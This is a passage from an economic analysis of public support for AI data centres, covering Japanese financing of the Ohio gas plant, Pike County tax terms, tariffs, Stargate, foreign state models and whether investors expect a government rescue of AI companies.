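If the Ohio gas plant costs $33.3 billion and pays out $4 billion a year, Japan receives $2 billion a year and needs almost 17 years to recover its money, even ignoring interest. After that, it receives only $400 million a year. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis describes the arrangement as essentially a loan rather than an ownership stake. Japan must wait unusually long for a lender, because it is repaid out of profits. It therefore takes much of an owner's risk without most of the long-term gain.

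Lenders have provided far less money than was announced. The government-owned Japan Bank for International Cooperation (JBIC) signed the first Ohio loan in April 2026. JBIC's *Financing for Natural Gas Generation Project in United States* (2026) reports that it lent about $630 million and that private banks brought the total to $1.885 billion. That is less than 6% of the announced $33.3 billion. JBIC calls the loan the initial investment and does not appear to have announced a second one for Ohio. *JBIC, Commercial Banks to Lend 2.2 B. Dollars for U.S. Investment* reports that further money for Ohio and two other early projects will depend on their progress. That condition protects Japan from paying for a plant that never gets its permits.

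Loans for other projects have followed. In August, JBIC (2026) reported a first loan of about $2.4 billion for a gas project in Pennsylvania. A second release by JBIC (2026) reported a loan of $2.2 billion for a gas project in Texas. Together with the loans for the first three projects, these come to about $6.8 billion, a little over 1% of what Japan promised.

Japan's public sector carries most of the risk on the Ohio loan, because a state-owned insurer, NEXI, covers the private banks' share. JBIC would also have to grow. If it kept lending a third of the total, the Ohio plant alone would require $11 billion from it, more than its new commitments worldwide in the year to March 2025, which IFR put at $9.4 billion. According to JBIC's *Interim Environmental Examination Report*, the bank agreed to fund the plant before the documents for a full environmental review were available, on condition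 that the review followed.

The promise could weaken if the tariff threat behind it disappeared. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the president could not use emergency law to impose the original country-by-country tariffs. Canary Media warned that SoftBank might pull out if courts removed the threat of higher tariffs. But JBIC signed the Ohio loan two months after the ruling, and the other two gas loans followed, so Japan evidently had other reasons to continue. Trump had replaced the tariffs with others, and Japan relies on the United States for defence. In September Japan's trade minister said that AI and chips would feature heavily in the next round of projects (Stan (2026), in *Japan says progress made on $550B pact*).

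A change of president is harder to plan for. JBIC's investment facility runs only until March 2029, while construction in Ohio should continue until 2032. Ric O'Connell, who runs the grid research group GridLab, told Gearino that the power plant would be "scaled way down or killed" once Trump left office. Gregory Auclair of the Peterson Institute thought Japan's short deadline made payment more likely, but that a new administration could change everything.

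### What local tax exemptions cost and yield

Local governments usually compete for a campus by offering tax breaks. Commissioners in Pike County, Ohio, have proposed to exempt each data centre from property tax for 15 years in return for fixed payments. They approved the draft terms on 18 November 2026, and the title of Salley (2026), *Finalized at 1:30 a.m., approved the same day*, suggests that the terms were completed that day. About 100 people attended a public meeting on the terms six days later (Buckeye Country 105.5, *Public Benefits Being Negotiated from Piketon-Area Massive Data Center Development*, 2026). The published draft includes the main payments (Pike County, 2026).

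| Payment | Amount | When the company pays |
|---|---|---|
| Early payments | $120 million | From signing until 2029, even if no building opens |
| Annual payments in place of property tax | $1.38 billion | $5.4 million a year for each operating building, for 15 years |
| Construction payments | $300 million | $100 million each when the first, third and fifth buildings get financing, if building materials are exempt from sales tax |
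| Guaranteed local sales tax | $1.5–2.25 billion | $5.9–8.8 million a year for each operating building, with conditions still under discussion |

The payments in place of property tax would come to $92 million a year with all 17 buildings running, or about $3,400 for each of the county's roughly 27,000 residents. OpenAI and SB Energy have also promised $40 million each for local projects. The county, where household incomes are among the lowest in Ohio, expects 2,500 permanent jobs with an average salary of $110,000.

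The payments look small relative to the cost of the campus. At Van Nieuwerburgh's prices, buildings for 10 GW would cost $110 billion. Even if tax officials valued them at a quarter of that, a 1% property tax would raise $275 million a year, three times the agreed payments. But for buildings on federal land, the fair comparison may be with no property tax, which would make the county's terms look much better.

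A state exemption could cost far more than the county's. Ohio charges 5.75% sales tax, and SB Energy is still discussing a data centre exemption with the state. The computing equipment for 10 GW would cost about $280 billion, and the tax on it would be $16 billion, or more than $6 million for each permanent job. This estimate covers only the first set of chips and assumes that the campus would be built in Ohio without the exemption. That assumption may be wrong, since a neighbouring state could offer one.

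Most of the local money also depends on how much gets built. If only two of the 17 buildings opened, roughly enough for the first 800 MW, the county would receive about $560–650 million instead of $3.3–4 billion. Lower payments are reasonable because fewer buildings need fewer services, but schools and villages that budgeted for the full amount would be left short. Tony Montgomery, a county commissioner, said in Inside Climate News' *The Coming Out Party for the Country's Largest Gas Power Plant* that the county had asked how to avoid being stuck with buildings nobody could use. The early payments partly address this concern, because the company owes them in any case.

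Pike County has bargained harder than some other counties. In 2025, Doña Ana County in New Mexico approved up to $165 billion in tax-favoured bonds for the Jupiter campus in return for about $360 million over 30 years. That is about $12 million a year, roughly an eighth of the annual payments to Pike County in place of property tax, although the two projects differ in size.

Virginia has the most useful record, because it has offered data centres a sales tax exemption since 2010 and its legislature's auditors have studied the results. In 2024 they reported that the exemption had saved companies $928 million in the 2023 financial year. The industry supported about 74,000 jobs, but most of the economic benefit came from construction. The state recovered about half of the revenue it gave up. Counties did better, because they can tax the computers as property. In the county that relies on them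 most, data centres provided almost a third of local revenue. Counties therefore have good reason to welcome a data centre even if it loses money for the state.

Whether a tax exemption benefits a state depends mainly on whether the company would have come anyway. The Virginia auditors estimated in 2019 that 90% of the investment by exempted data centre companies would have gone elsewhere without the exemption. The economist Timothy Bartik reviewed studies of business incentives in general and concluded that incentives change only 2–25% of location choices. Data centres are probably more sensitive than most businesses, because they can work far from their customers and buy billions of dollars of taxable equipment every few years. But if every state offers the same exemption, they all lose revenue, and the exemptions move little investment between states and mostly raise the companies' profits.

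### Loans, tariffs, shareholdings and purchases

Federal energy loans, which mostly go to large, established utilities, support the electricity supply rather than the data centres. The Energy Department lent $1 billion for the reactor restart at Three Mile Island. It also guaranteed $1.6 billion of borrowing by American Electric Power (AEP), the utility that serves the Ohio campus, to rebuild about 5,000 miles of power lines in five states. If the guarantee lowers AEP's interest rate by one percentage point, it saves $16 million a year. The lines will remain useful to other customers if an AI company fails, so guaranteeing this borrowing is one of the safer ways to support the boom.

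Tariffs affect where companies put their chips. In January 2026 Trump imposed a 25% tariff on certain advanced AI chips but exempted those for American data centres. The exemption is worth more than any of the tax breaks. If the tariff applied to all $28 billion of equipment in a one-gigawatt campus, it would cost $7 billion, about ten times the value of the faster write-off. A company building in the United States therefore depends on an exemption that a president can withdraw.

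Export rules can also change within months. In April 2025 the US government stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China without a licence, and the company took a $4.5 billion charge for chips it could no longer sell. A few months later the government agreed to license sales in return for 15% of the revenue, and in December Trump said Nvidia could sell a better chip, the H200, for a 25% share. Export limits leave more chips for American buyers during a shortage. They also encourage China to develop its own suppliers, which may eventually make the world's supply less concentrated.

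In August 2025 the US government also agreed to take about 10% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, mostly by converting grants that Intel had already won. In the weeks around the deal, SoftBank agreed to invest $2 billion in Intel and Nvidia agreed to invest $5 billion. Intel is one of the few companies that might compete with TSMC in making advanced chips, so if the investment works, chip buyers will have a second manufacturer. But the government now regulates, subsidises and partly owns Intel, so it may be reluctant to let a better competitor win.

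Public purchasing is small compared with private spending. The Pentagon's main cloud contract, shared by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, is worth up to $9 billion over several years. Anthropic spent more than that on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Government orders matter less as a source of growth than as a sign of approval and as steady income if private demand falls.

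Publicly funded compute gives researchers some access that doesn't depend on a cloud company's prices. Britain's Isambard-AI, a £225 million national machine at the University of Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips, each roughly equal to an H100. Together they provide about 0.03% of the world's AI computing power as of the end of 2025. In the United States, the Energy Department is building machines for its laboratories with Nvidia and Oracle. Japan has joined the department's Genesis Mission, which applies AI to science, in a $1 billion partnership (Department of Energy's *United States and Japan Announce Historic $1 Billion Partnership*). These machines are useful for research but far too small to replace a hyperscaler, and they increase demand for the same suppliers' chips.

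### Stargate since the White House announcement

In January 2025, President Trump announced Stargate at the White House with the heads of OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle. Stargate is a plan to invest $500 billion in American AI infrastructure over four years, and the companies said they would begin spending $100 billion immediately. The government provided no money, but it publicized the project and offered help with permits and electricity.

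Stargate has since become a name for a group of separate projects whose main user is OpenAI. In July 2026, ServerNews' *Stargate* (2026) summarised an assessment that the plan faced serious risks and had yet to be proven as working infrastructure. Several sites are already running or being built, however. The first, in Abilene, Texas, was partly running by September 2025, and Industrial Info Resources' *Abilene's Stargate Project Campus Leads Texas' $89.5 Billion* puts it at the top of its list of data centres under construction in the state. *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power* (Thomas, 2026) reports that a second Texas campus, Frontier, was well under way by October 2026.

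The Jupiter campus in New Mexico, also part of Stargate, is under construction. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects that it will hold 5.1 million H100-equivalents by late 2028, about a quarter of the world's total at the end of 2025. Oracle will own the chips and OpenAI will use them. *Oracle пообещала 2 ГВт возобновляемой энергии для Нью-Мексико* (Darth Sahara, 2026) puts the cost at $165 billion and reports protests and lawsuits. To calm opposition, Oracle has promised 2 GW of renewable energy for the state, although the campus itself will run on gas.

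Stargate's progress suggests that private contracts and state permits have mattered more than the White House ceremony. State support can change quickly. Texas paused approvals for data centre gas plants for about two months in autumn 2026, then approved 5 GW in a week. Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa has said she would pause all data centre permits until the state has new safeguards, which could stop even developers with federal support.

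### Gulf, Chinese and European models

Gulf governments invest mainly through sovereign wealth funds, which manage the state's savings. MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund, was one of Stargate's four original investors and has also bought into American data centre companies. It has no depositors who can withdraw their money, so it can hold investments for a long time. The United Arab Emirates also wants American chips for a planned 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi and needs export licences to get them. Its investments in American AI therefore also help it keep the US government's approval. A fall in AI revenue would hurt both the campus and the country's investments abroad.

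China's government directs more of the construction. Its "East Data, West Computing" programme, which began in 2022, steers data centres towards eight regional hubs, many of them in western provinces with spare land and power. A state chip fund raised 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion, in 2024. Some local governments have cut electricity bills for data centres that use Chinese chips, and Beijing has told state-funded sites to avoid foreign ones. These measures create a market for Huawei and other alternatives to Nvidia. But local officials all received the same signal at about the same time, and some built data centres that had few users in 2024 and 2025. State direction, like private competition, can therefore produce surplus capacity.

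The EU uses public money to bring in private investors. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said in November 2026 that Europe plans seven AI "gigafactories", or large computing centres, for about €30 billion. At Van Nieuwerburgh's prices, that would buy less than one gigawatt of capacity, under a tenth of the Ohio campus. The sites would still give European researchers and companies an alternative to American clouds, and spreading them over several countries would protect against local failures. They would offer less independence from American chip suppliers. Stan reports that the EU's 2025 trade deal with the United States commits it to buying $40 billion worth of American chips, which is more than the cost of the whole gigafactory programme.

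### More capacity, but on whose bet?

The Ohio gas plant is the best evidence that policy can add something useful. If the data centres closed, a completed 9.2 GW plant could more than cover the 6.8 GW shortfall on PJM's grid, which includes Ohio. SB Energy has also promised to sell spare power to the grid and cut the campus's use in emergencies. Few private investors would have financed such a large plant without a long contract, but Japan's lenders can wait many years to be repaid.

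The plant would still be a poor investment without the campus. Gearino reports a cost of $3,586 per kilowatt, two to three times what an efficient gas plant cost two years earlier. To repay that over 20 years at 8% interest, each kilowatt must earn about $365 a year after fuel and running costs. At PJM's latest capacity price, it would earn about $119. The rest would have to come from selling electricity or from a data centre willing to pay more. If OpenAI left, Ohio might still have a working power station, with Japan bearing the loss.

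Government support for one project can also keep others from being built. Bloomberg's *Trump-Backed Gas Project Has Competitors Rattled Over Risks* (2026) reports that when Trump announced the plant, two people in the power industry said it could take capital away from other projects, and one expected companies to reconsider their own plans. They are competitors, so they have an interest in criticising it. But gas turbines are scarce, and SoftBank says it has already reserved enough of them. If a politically favoured plant takes turbines that several smaller ones would have used, the region gains little capacity and depends more on one site.

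The larger worry is that the Ohio project's many backers, despite their different reasons for taking part, all need one customer, OpenAI, to fill the campus and pay its rent. Japan's state lender, its insurer and the country's largest banks are financing the power plant. SoftBank owns most of the developer and a large stake in OpenAI, and Nvidia has guaranteed the lease. Local schools may also come to rely on payments for each operating building. "They're basically all bankrolling each other," Van Nieuwerburgh told Inside Climate News about the companies involved.

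Governments could ask for more in return for their support. The Energy Department already requires SB Energy to pay for power lines and a faster clean-up. It could also require sites on public land to accept chips from more than one supplier, or reserve some capacity for other tenants. Either condition would make a campus easier to reuse if its main tenant failed. Nvidia instead has the exclusive right to supply the Ohio campus, including any part on federal land.

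## Whether investors expect a government rescue

If OpenAI stopped paying rent in Ohio, its landlord, its lenders, the local schools and Nvidia, which guarantees the lease, would all have reason to ask the federal government for help. Investors who expect the government to agree may already be lending on easier terms. Economists call this expectation an implicit guarantee because no law or contract obliges the government to rescue the borrower.

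### How an expected rescue makes loans cheaper

A lender charges more than the safe interest rate to cover the losses it expects. Suppose a borrower has a chance p of defaulting in any year, the lender would then lose a share L of the loan, and the lender puts the chance of a government rescue at q. Leaving out any extra charge for uncertainty,

interest rate = safe rate + p × L × (1 − q)

If the safe interest rate is 5% and a borrower has a 5% chance each year of a default that would lose the lender 40% of the loan, a lender that expects no rescue charges 7%. If the lender thinks the government is 75% likely to cover the loss, it charges 5.5%. On $100 billion of debt, the borrower saves $1.5 billion a year. Taxpayers take on an expected cost of the same size and receive no fee.

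Cheaper debt leads to more building. A data centre that earns 6% a year on its cost loses money if it borrows at 7% but makes money at 5.5%. Lenders who expect a rescue also have less reason to check what they are financing. If checks would halve the losses on that $100 billion, they are worth $1 billion a year to lenders who expect no rescue, but only $250 million to lenders who think one is 75% likely.

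Farhi and Tirole showed in *Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch, and Systemic Bailouts* (2012) that expecting a rescue can also make one more likely. A government may let one company fail but is more likely to step in when many fail together, so each company has a reason to take the same risks as the others. A cloud company that depends on the same two AI labs as its competitors might expect more help than one with different customers.

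### Looking for the guarantee in prices

Economists have mostly studied implicit guarantees at banks. One method compares the bond yields of large and small institutions with similar risks. Acharya, Anginer and Warburton found in *The End of Market Discipline?* that investors charged most American financial companies more when they took more risk, but barely did so for the largest. They estimated that expected support lowered the largest institutions' annual borrowing costs by about 0.3 percentage points on average between 1990 and 2012.

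Credit ratings provide another estimate, because agencies often rate a bank both with and without government support. If support raises the rating from A to AA, the usual difference in interest rates between those ratings measures what the support is worth. Researchers can also study how prices react to news. In 1984 a senior American regulator told Congress that the 11 largest banks were too big to fail, and shares in those banks rose.

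Economists do not appear to have published any such test for AI borrowers, and one would be hard to run. The AI labs have few traded bonds. Microsoft and Alphabet already borrow so cheaply that a government guarantee would barely lower their rates. Project bonds often carry a promise from Meta, Google or Nvidia, so an investor who accepts a low yield may be relying on that promise rather than on a government rescue.

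The available prices suggest that lenders to weaker companies are not counting on a rescue. CoreWeave's unsecured bonds yielded 17.9% in late November 2026, about 12 percentage points more than Meta's. If bondholders would lose 60% in a default, that gap would compensate them for a 20% chance of default each year. Some bondholders may still hope for a rescue, and the yield could be even higher if they didn't. But investors confident of a rescue would have bought the bonds until the yield fell.

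Lenders also still care who the tenant is. Feeley (2026), in *The Next Fannie Mae Is Made of GPUs*, reports that CoreWeave's investment-grade loan in March cost 2.25 percentage points over the benchmark rate. Its newest loan, which relies on unrated or lower-rated customers, cost 5.5 points over the benchmark, though the chips were much the same. Loans tied to Oracle's Jupiter campus fell further after September, to near 80 cents on the dollar. Feeley predicts that Washington will eventually back data centre debt because it won't let strategic computing capacity shut down. This may be right, but lenders who already expected it would worry much less about tenants and delays.

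### The "backstop" remark

The public argument about a rescue began on 5 November 2025, when OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said at a Wall Street Journal event that the company was looking to banks, private equity and perhaps governments to help finance chips. Tom's Hardware quotes Friar describing "the backstop, the guarantee that allows the financing to happen", which would make the financing cheaper and let a company borrow more against the same equipment. Friar replied "Exactly" when the interviewer asked whether this meant a federal backstop for chip investment.

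Friar withdrew the remark that evening, writing that "OpenAI is not seeking a government backstop for our infrastructure commitments" and that the word "backstop" had "muddied the point", according to Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree*. The next day, chief executive Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI did "not have or want government guarantees for OpenAI datacenters" and that taxpayers should not bail out companies that lose in the market. He said the company had discussed loan guarantees only for American chip factories.

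David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, wrote that there would be "no federal bailout". He reasoned that the country had at least five major developers of leading models, so if one failed, others would take its place. Officials speaking anonymously said a day later that a backstop was not under consideration, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025).

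Friar had described an explicit guarantee given before the chips were bought, not a rescue after a failure. Many critics treated the two as the same. They are related, because a government that has guaranteed a loan must pay the lender if the borrower fails. But an explicit guarantee at least has published terms, and the government can charge for it.

OpenAI had already asked for public support in writing. A letter to Altman from Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) cites OpenAI's request of 27 October 2025 to extend the 35% tax credit for chip factories to AI servers and data centres. OpenAI had also suggested grants, loans or loan guarantees for American manufacturers, including makers of grid equipment. Warren argues that Altman ruled out guarantees for OpenAI but left open industry-wide guarantees that would benefit it. That is a fair reading of Altman's words, although a guarantee for a transformer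 factory would protect the factory's lenders and would not pay OpenAI's rent.

If investors had been expecting a rescue, bonds of the weaker AI borrowers should have fallen in price when the White House ruled one out. Insurance against an Oracle default did become more expensive that autumn, but Oracle was also borrowing heavily, so it is unclear which news investors were reacting to.

### Congress and the president in 2026

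In a November 2025 letter to Sacks, published by the Senate Banking Committee, Warren suggested that OpenAI might be pursuing "a deliberate strategy to entangle itself with the federal government" and the economy so that it would become too important to fail. Sacks had not replied by the end of January.

In late October 2026, 13 House Democrats led by Greg Casar and Maxine Waters introduced a resolution against an AI rescue. The resolution (Casar, 2026) calls on Congress to refuse new money or "exceptional regulatory support" to AI companies in danger of collapse and to financial institutions that get into trouble because of AI. *Democrats Push to Prevent Taxpayer Bailouts for AI Companies* (Luckey, 2026) reports that failing companies would go through ordinary bankruptcy and households would receive direct aid. The resolution also asks for more disclosure of AI debts. According to *‘Let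 Them Fail’* (Manríquez, 2026), Democrats won control of Congress days after the resolution was introduced, and Casar wants a vote early in the new session.

The resolution would not bind anyone even if it passed. In March, the *No Bailout for Crypto Act* (Durbin, Warren and colleagues, 2026) had gone further for another industry, seeking a legal ban on rescues of digital-asset companies. But Congress can change a law quickly. In 2008 the House rejected the $700 billion bank rescue on 29 September, share prices plunged, and the House passed a revised version four days later. Lenders who remember that week may doubt a promise, made when markets are calm, that the government won't rescue companies.

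President Trump's actions in November 2026 probably made a rescue seem more likely. Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive over a personal and national-security controversy, and Nvidia's shares fell. Trump then called into a board meeting to argue for Huang's return. *Too big to fail* (Curi, Caputo and Isenstadt, 2026) reports that Trump's allies had used that phrase about Huang. Trump said the directors were much easier to convince after the shares fell, according to *Trump's push to reinstate Jensen Huang* (Reklaitis, 2026).

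The president intervened in Nvidia partly because its shares had fallen. This was not a bailout in the usual sense, because Nvidia received no public money and the government took on none of its debts. Senator Bernie Sanders responded that "Big Tech oligarchs" should rescue failing AI companies themselves, according to Common Dreams' *‘Too Big to Fail’?* (2026).

### Would nationalisation be a rescue?

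Alex Karp, who runs the software company Palantir, thinks the AI labs may want the government to take them over. *Palantir CEO Says AI Apocalypse Hype Is Mostly About Dodging Liability* (Novak, 2026) quotes his view that the labs were in effect asking, "Nationalize us, please." In a September 2026 interview with CNBC, Karp argued that the labs' own warnings of catastrophe imply legal liability too large for investors to bear, and that customers might also sue over the use of their data. He said only a government could provide protection on that scale, perhaps in return for half the company.

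Karp was guessing at the labs' motives, and doubted that Anthropic would file to sell shares to the public. Anthropic did sell shares to the public two months later, so many investors were evidently willing to bear the liability. Karp also expected a government stake to reduce a lab's value severalfold, which would make it a poor rescue for shareholders.

Sanders wants public ownership for a different reason. His plan would use a tax paid in shares to give the public half of the large AI companies while they are still valuable. Karp predicted in June that full nationalisation would come within two years and make that plan look moderate, according to The Next Web's *Palantir’s Karp says Sanders will regret only asking for 50%* (2026).

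Whether a government takeover rescues investors depends on its terms. When the US government took control of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in 2008, their shareholders lost nearly everything, but their bondholders received every payment. For decades, those bondholders had accepted low interest rates because they expected the government to support the companies, though no law required it to. The support cost the Treasury about $190 billion before the companies began to pay it back.

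### What a government might save

Suppose a neocloud owes $10 billion and its chips and contracts would sell for $6 billion. The government could respond in several ways, with very different results for investors.

| Government action | Shareholders | Lenders | Customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the company $5 billion | Keep their shares, now worth about $1 billion | Repaid in full | Keep the service |
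| Buy the loans at face value | Lose everything if the government then enforces the debt | Repaid in full | Depend on the government's next decision |
| Lend $500 million to keep it running in bankruptcy | Lose everything | Lose about $4 billion | Keep the service while a buyer takes over |
| Rent its idle chips | May keep something | Lose less | Keep the service if the rent covers running costs |

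Renting idle chips could be a good deal for the public or a hidden subsidy, depending on the price. If rents fell to $1 per chip per hour in a glut, the government could rent all 421,000 chips in a one-gigawatt campus for $3.7 billion a year and let universities use them. If it paid $2.90, the rent the owner might need to cover its debts, it would spend $10.7 billion a year on the same computing. The extra $7 billion would go to the owner and its lenders.

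### Banks, carmakers and telephone networks

In 2008 the US government mainly protected banks' lenders. The Treasury invested about $245 billion in banks and eventually got back more than that. Bondholders of the largest surviving banks lost nothing, while shareholders kept reduced stakes. Officials feared that if one bank defaulted, lenders would withdraw their money from others. Washington Mutual was an exception. Regulators seized it and sold it to JPMorgan Chase. Customers could use their branches the next day, but shareholders and many bondholders suffered heavy losses.

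The carmakers' investors did much worse. General Motors went through bankruptcy in 2009 with government loans. Its shareholders got nothing, and bondholders owed $27 billion received a tenth of the new company and rights to buy more. The factories kept working. The Treasury put about $50 billion into General Motors, partly because no private lender would finance such a large bankruptcy during a financial crisis. It lost about $11 billion of that money.

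After 2000 the telecoms companies received no such help, and most of their networks survived. WorldCom went bankrupt in 2002 but kept carrying calls and internet traffic throughout the bankruptcy, and Verizon later bought the company. Global Crossing, which owned undersea cables, sold control to a Singaporean company for $250 million. The government reviewed the sale on security grounds and imposed conditions, but did not pay for it. The European network KPNQwest, however, ran short of cash almost at once. Its administrators asked customers for money to keep it running, and parts of it shut down within weeks.

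Failures of AI companies would resemble the telecoms cases more than the bank failures. Unlike bank depositors, a lab's customers gain nothing by rushing to leave before others do. A new owner can take over a data centre and can copy a trained model to other chips. If OpenAI failed, its computing power would become available to a competitor taking on its customers, although moving the customers' software would take time. But the car rescues suggest that if AI lenders failed in large numbers, the owner of a sound data centre might find no one willing to finance even a short bankruptcy.

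### The case for expecting help

National security is the strongest reason for the US government to rescue the few companies investing most in AI computing. Officials regard AI as central to competition with China, and the armed forces buy cloud services from these companies. Hospitals, banks and public agencies also depend on them. The government already subsidises the industry and owns part of Intel, so it has its own investments to protect.

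Protecting national security doesn't require saving a lab's shareholders, however. The government can keep a lab in American hands through its power to approve the buyer. It used that power when Global Crossing was sold, approving the buyer with conditions. Albergotti (2025), in *Why OpenAI won't need a government bailout*, argues that there is no parallel between banks and technology companies, and that failure is normal in Silicon Valley. This is convincing for a single lab, but less so for a general fall in AI spending, which would also affect lenders, insurers and pension funds.

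Large technology companies could also step in. Microsoft could afford it and, as OpenAI's largest known supplier, has good reason to keep OpenAI's service going, though it has no duty to. If Microsoft bought a failing competitor or a neocloud, taxpayers might pay nothing, but ownership of computing would become more concentrated. Bank customers faced the same trade-off in 2008, when JPMorgan grew by taking over Bear Stearns and Washington Mutual.

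Public hostility makes it politically risky to help specific companies. Besides the House resolution, politicians face pressure from campaign groups to commit early to opposing a bailout. Revolving Door Project's *RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout* (2026) urges Democrats to reject public funding for the industry under any circumstances. Politicians of both parties have reason to listen because the bank rescues angered the public.

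Support for the whole credit market is more likely than a rescue of one AI company. Since 2010, US law has barred the Federal Reserve from emergency lending designed for a single failing company, but it can still support many borrowers at once. In March 2020 the Fed announced that it would buy corporate bonds. Yields fell weeks before it bought any, and it eventually bought only about $14 billion. A similar programme today would include hyperscalers' bonds because they make up so much of the market. It would help lenders to AI companies without any official deciding to save an AI company. The House resolution's objection to exceptional support for financial institutions seems aimed partly at that possibility.

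### Planning for failure

Since the 2008 crisis, large banks have had to write resolution plans, often called living wills, which explain how each bank could fail without public money or a wider panic. *Why watering down resolution plans is a bad idea* (Bautzer, 2026) defends them, arguing that "Bank failures are inevitable; banking crises are not". Authorities don't always follow the plans. When Credit Suisse collapsed in 2023, the Swiss government arranged a sale to UBS, with public guarantees, instead of using the prepared plan.

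A plan for an AI lab or cloud company would begin with a list of the services that hospitals, banks and public agencies cannot quickly replace. The company would keep up-to-date copies of the models and software behind those services where an administrator could reach them. Its leases and power contracts would have to let a new owner take over instead of ending when the company went bankrupt. Key engineers would need a reason to stay, perhaps a bonus from a protected fund.

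The plan would also need cash, as KPNQwest's customers discovered. On the earlier estimates, electricity, staff and repairs for a one-gigawatt campus cost about $1.1 billion a year. Six months would cost about $550 million, or 1.3% of the campus's construction cost. If the company had to set this money aside while it was financially healthy, taxpayers would not have to supply it later. An essential service usually needs only a small part of a campus, so a reserve for that service alone could be much smaller.

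Britain already has parts of such a system. Its rules for critical third parties require designated cloud companies to prepare for the termination of services that matter to finance. It also has a special form of bankruptcy for energy suppliers. When the supplier Bulb failed in 2021, its shareholders lost their investment, but administrators used government loans to keep supplying about 1.5 million households until a competitor took over.

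Calling a company critical could persuade lenders that the government will rescue it. Regulators could reduce that risk by requiring the company to issue debt that converts into shares, or loses its value, before any public money goes in. Large banks already issue such debt. For AI borrowers, the price of this debt would also provide evidence, now missing, about whether investors expect a rescue. If it paid hardly more than the company's safest debt, that would mean investors either saw little danger of failure or did not expect to bear the loss.
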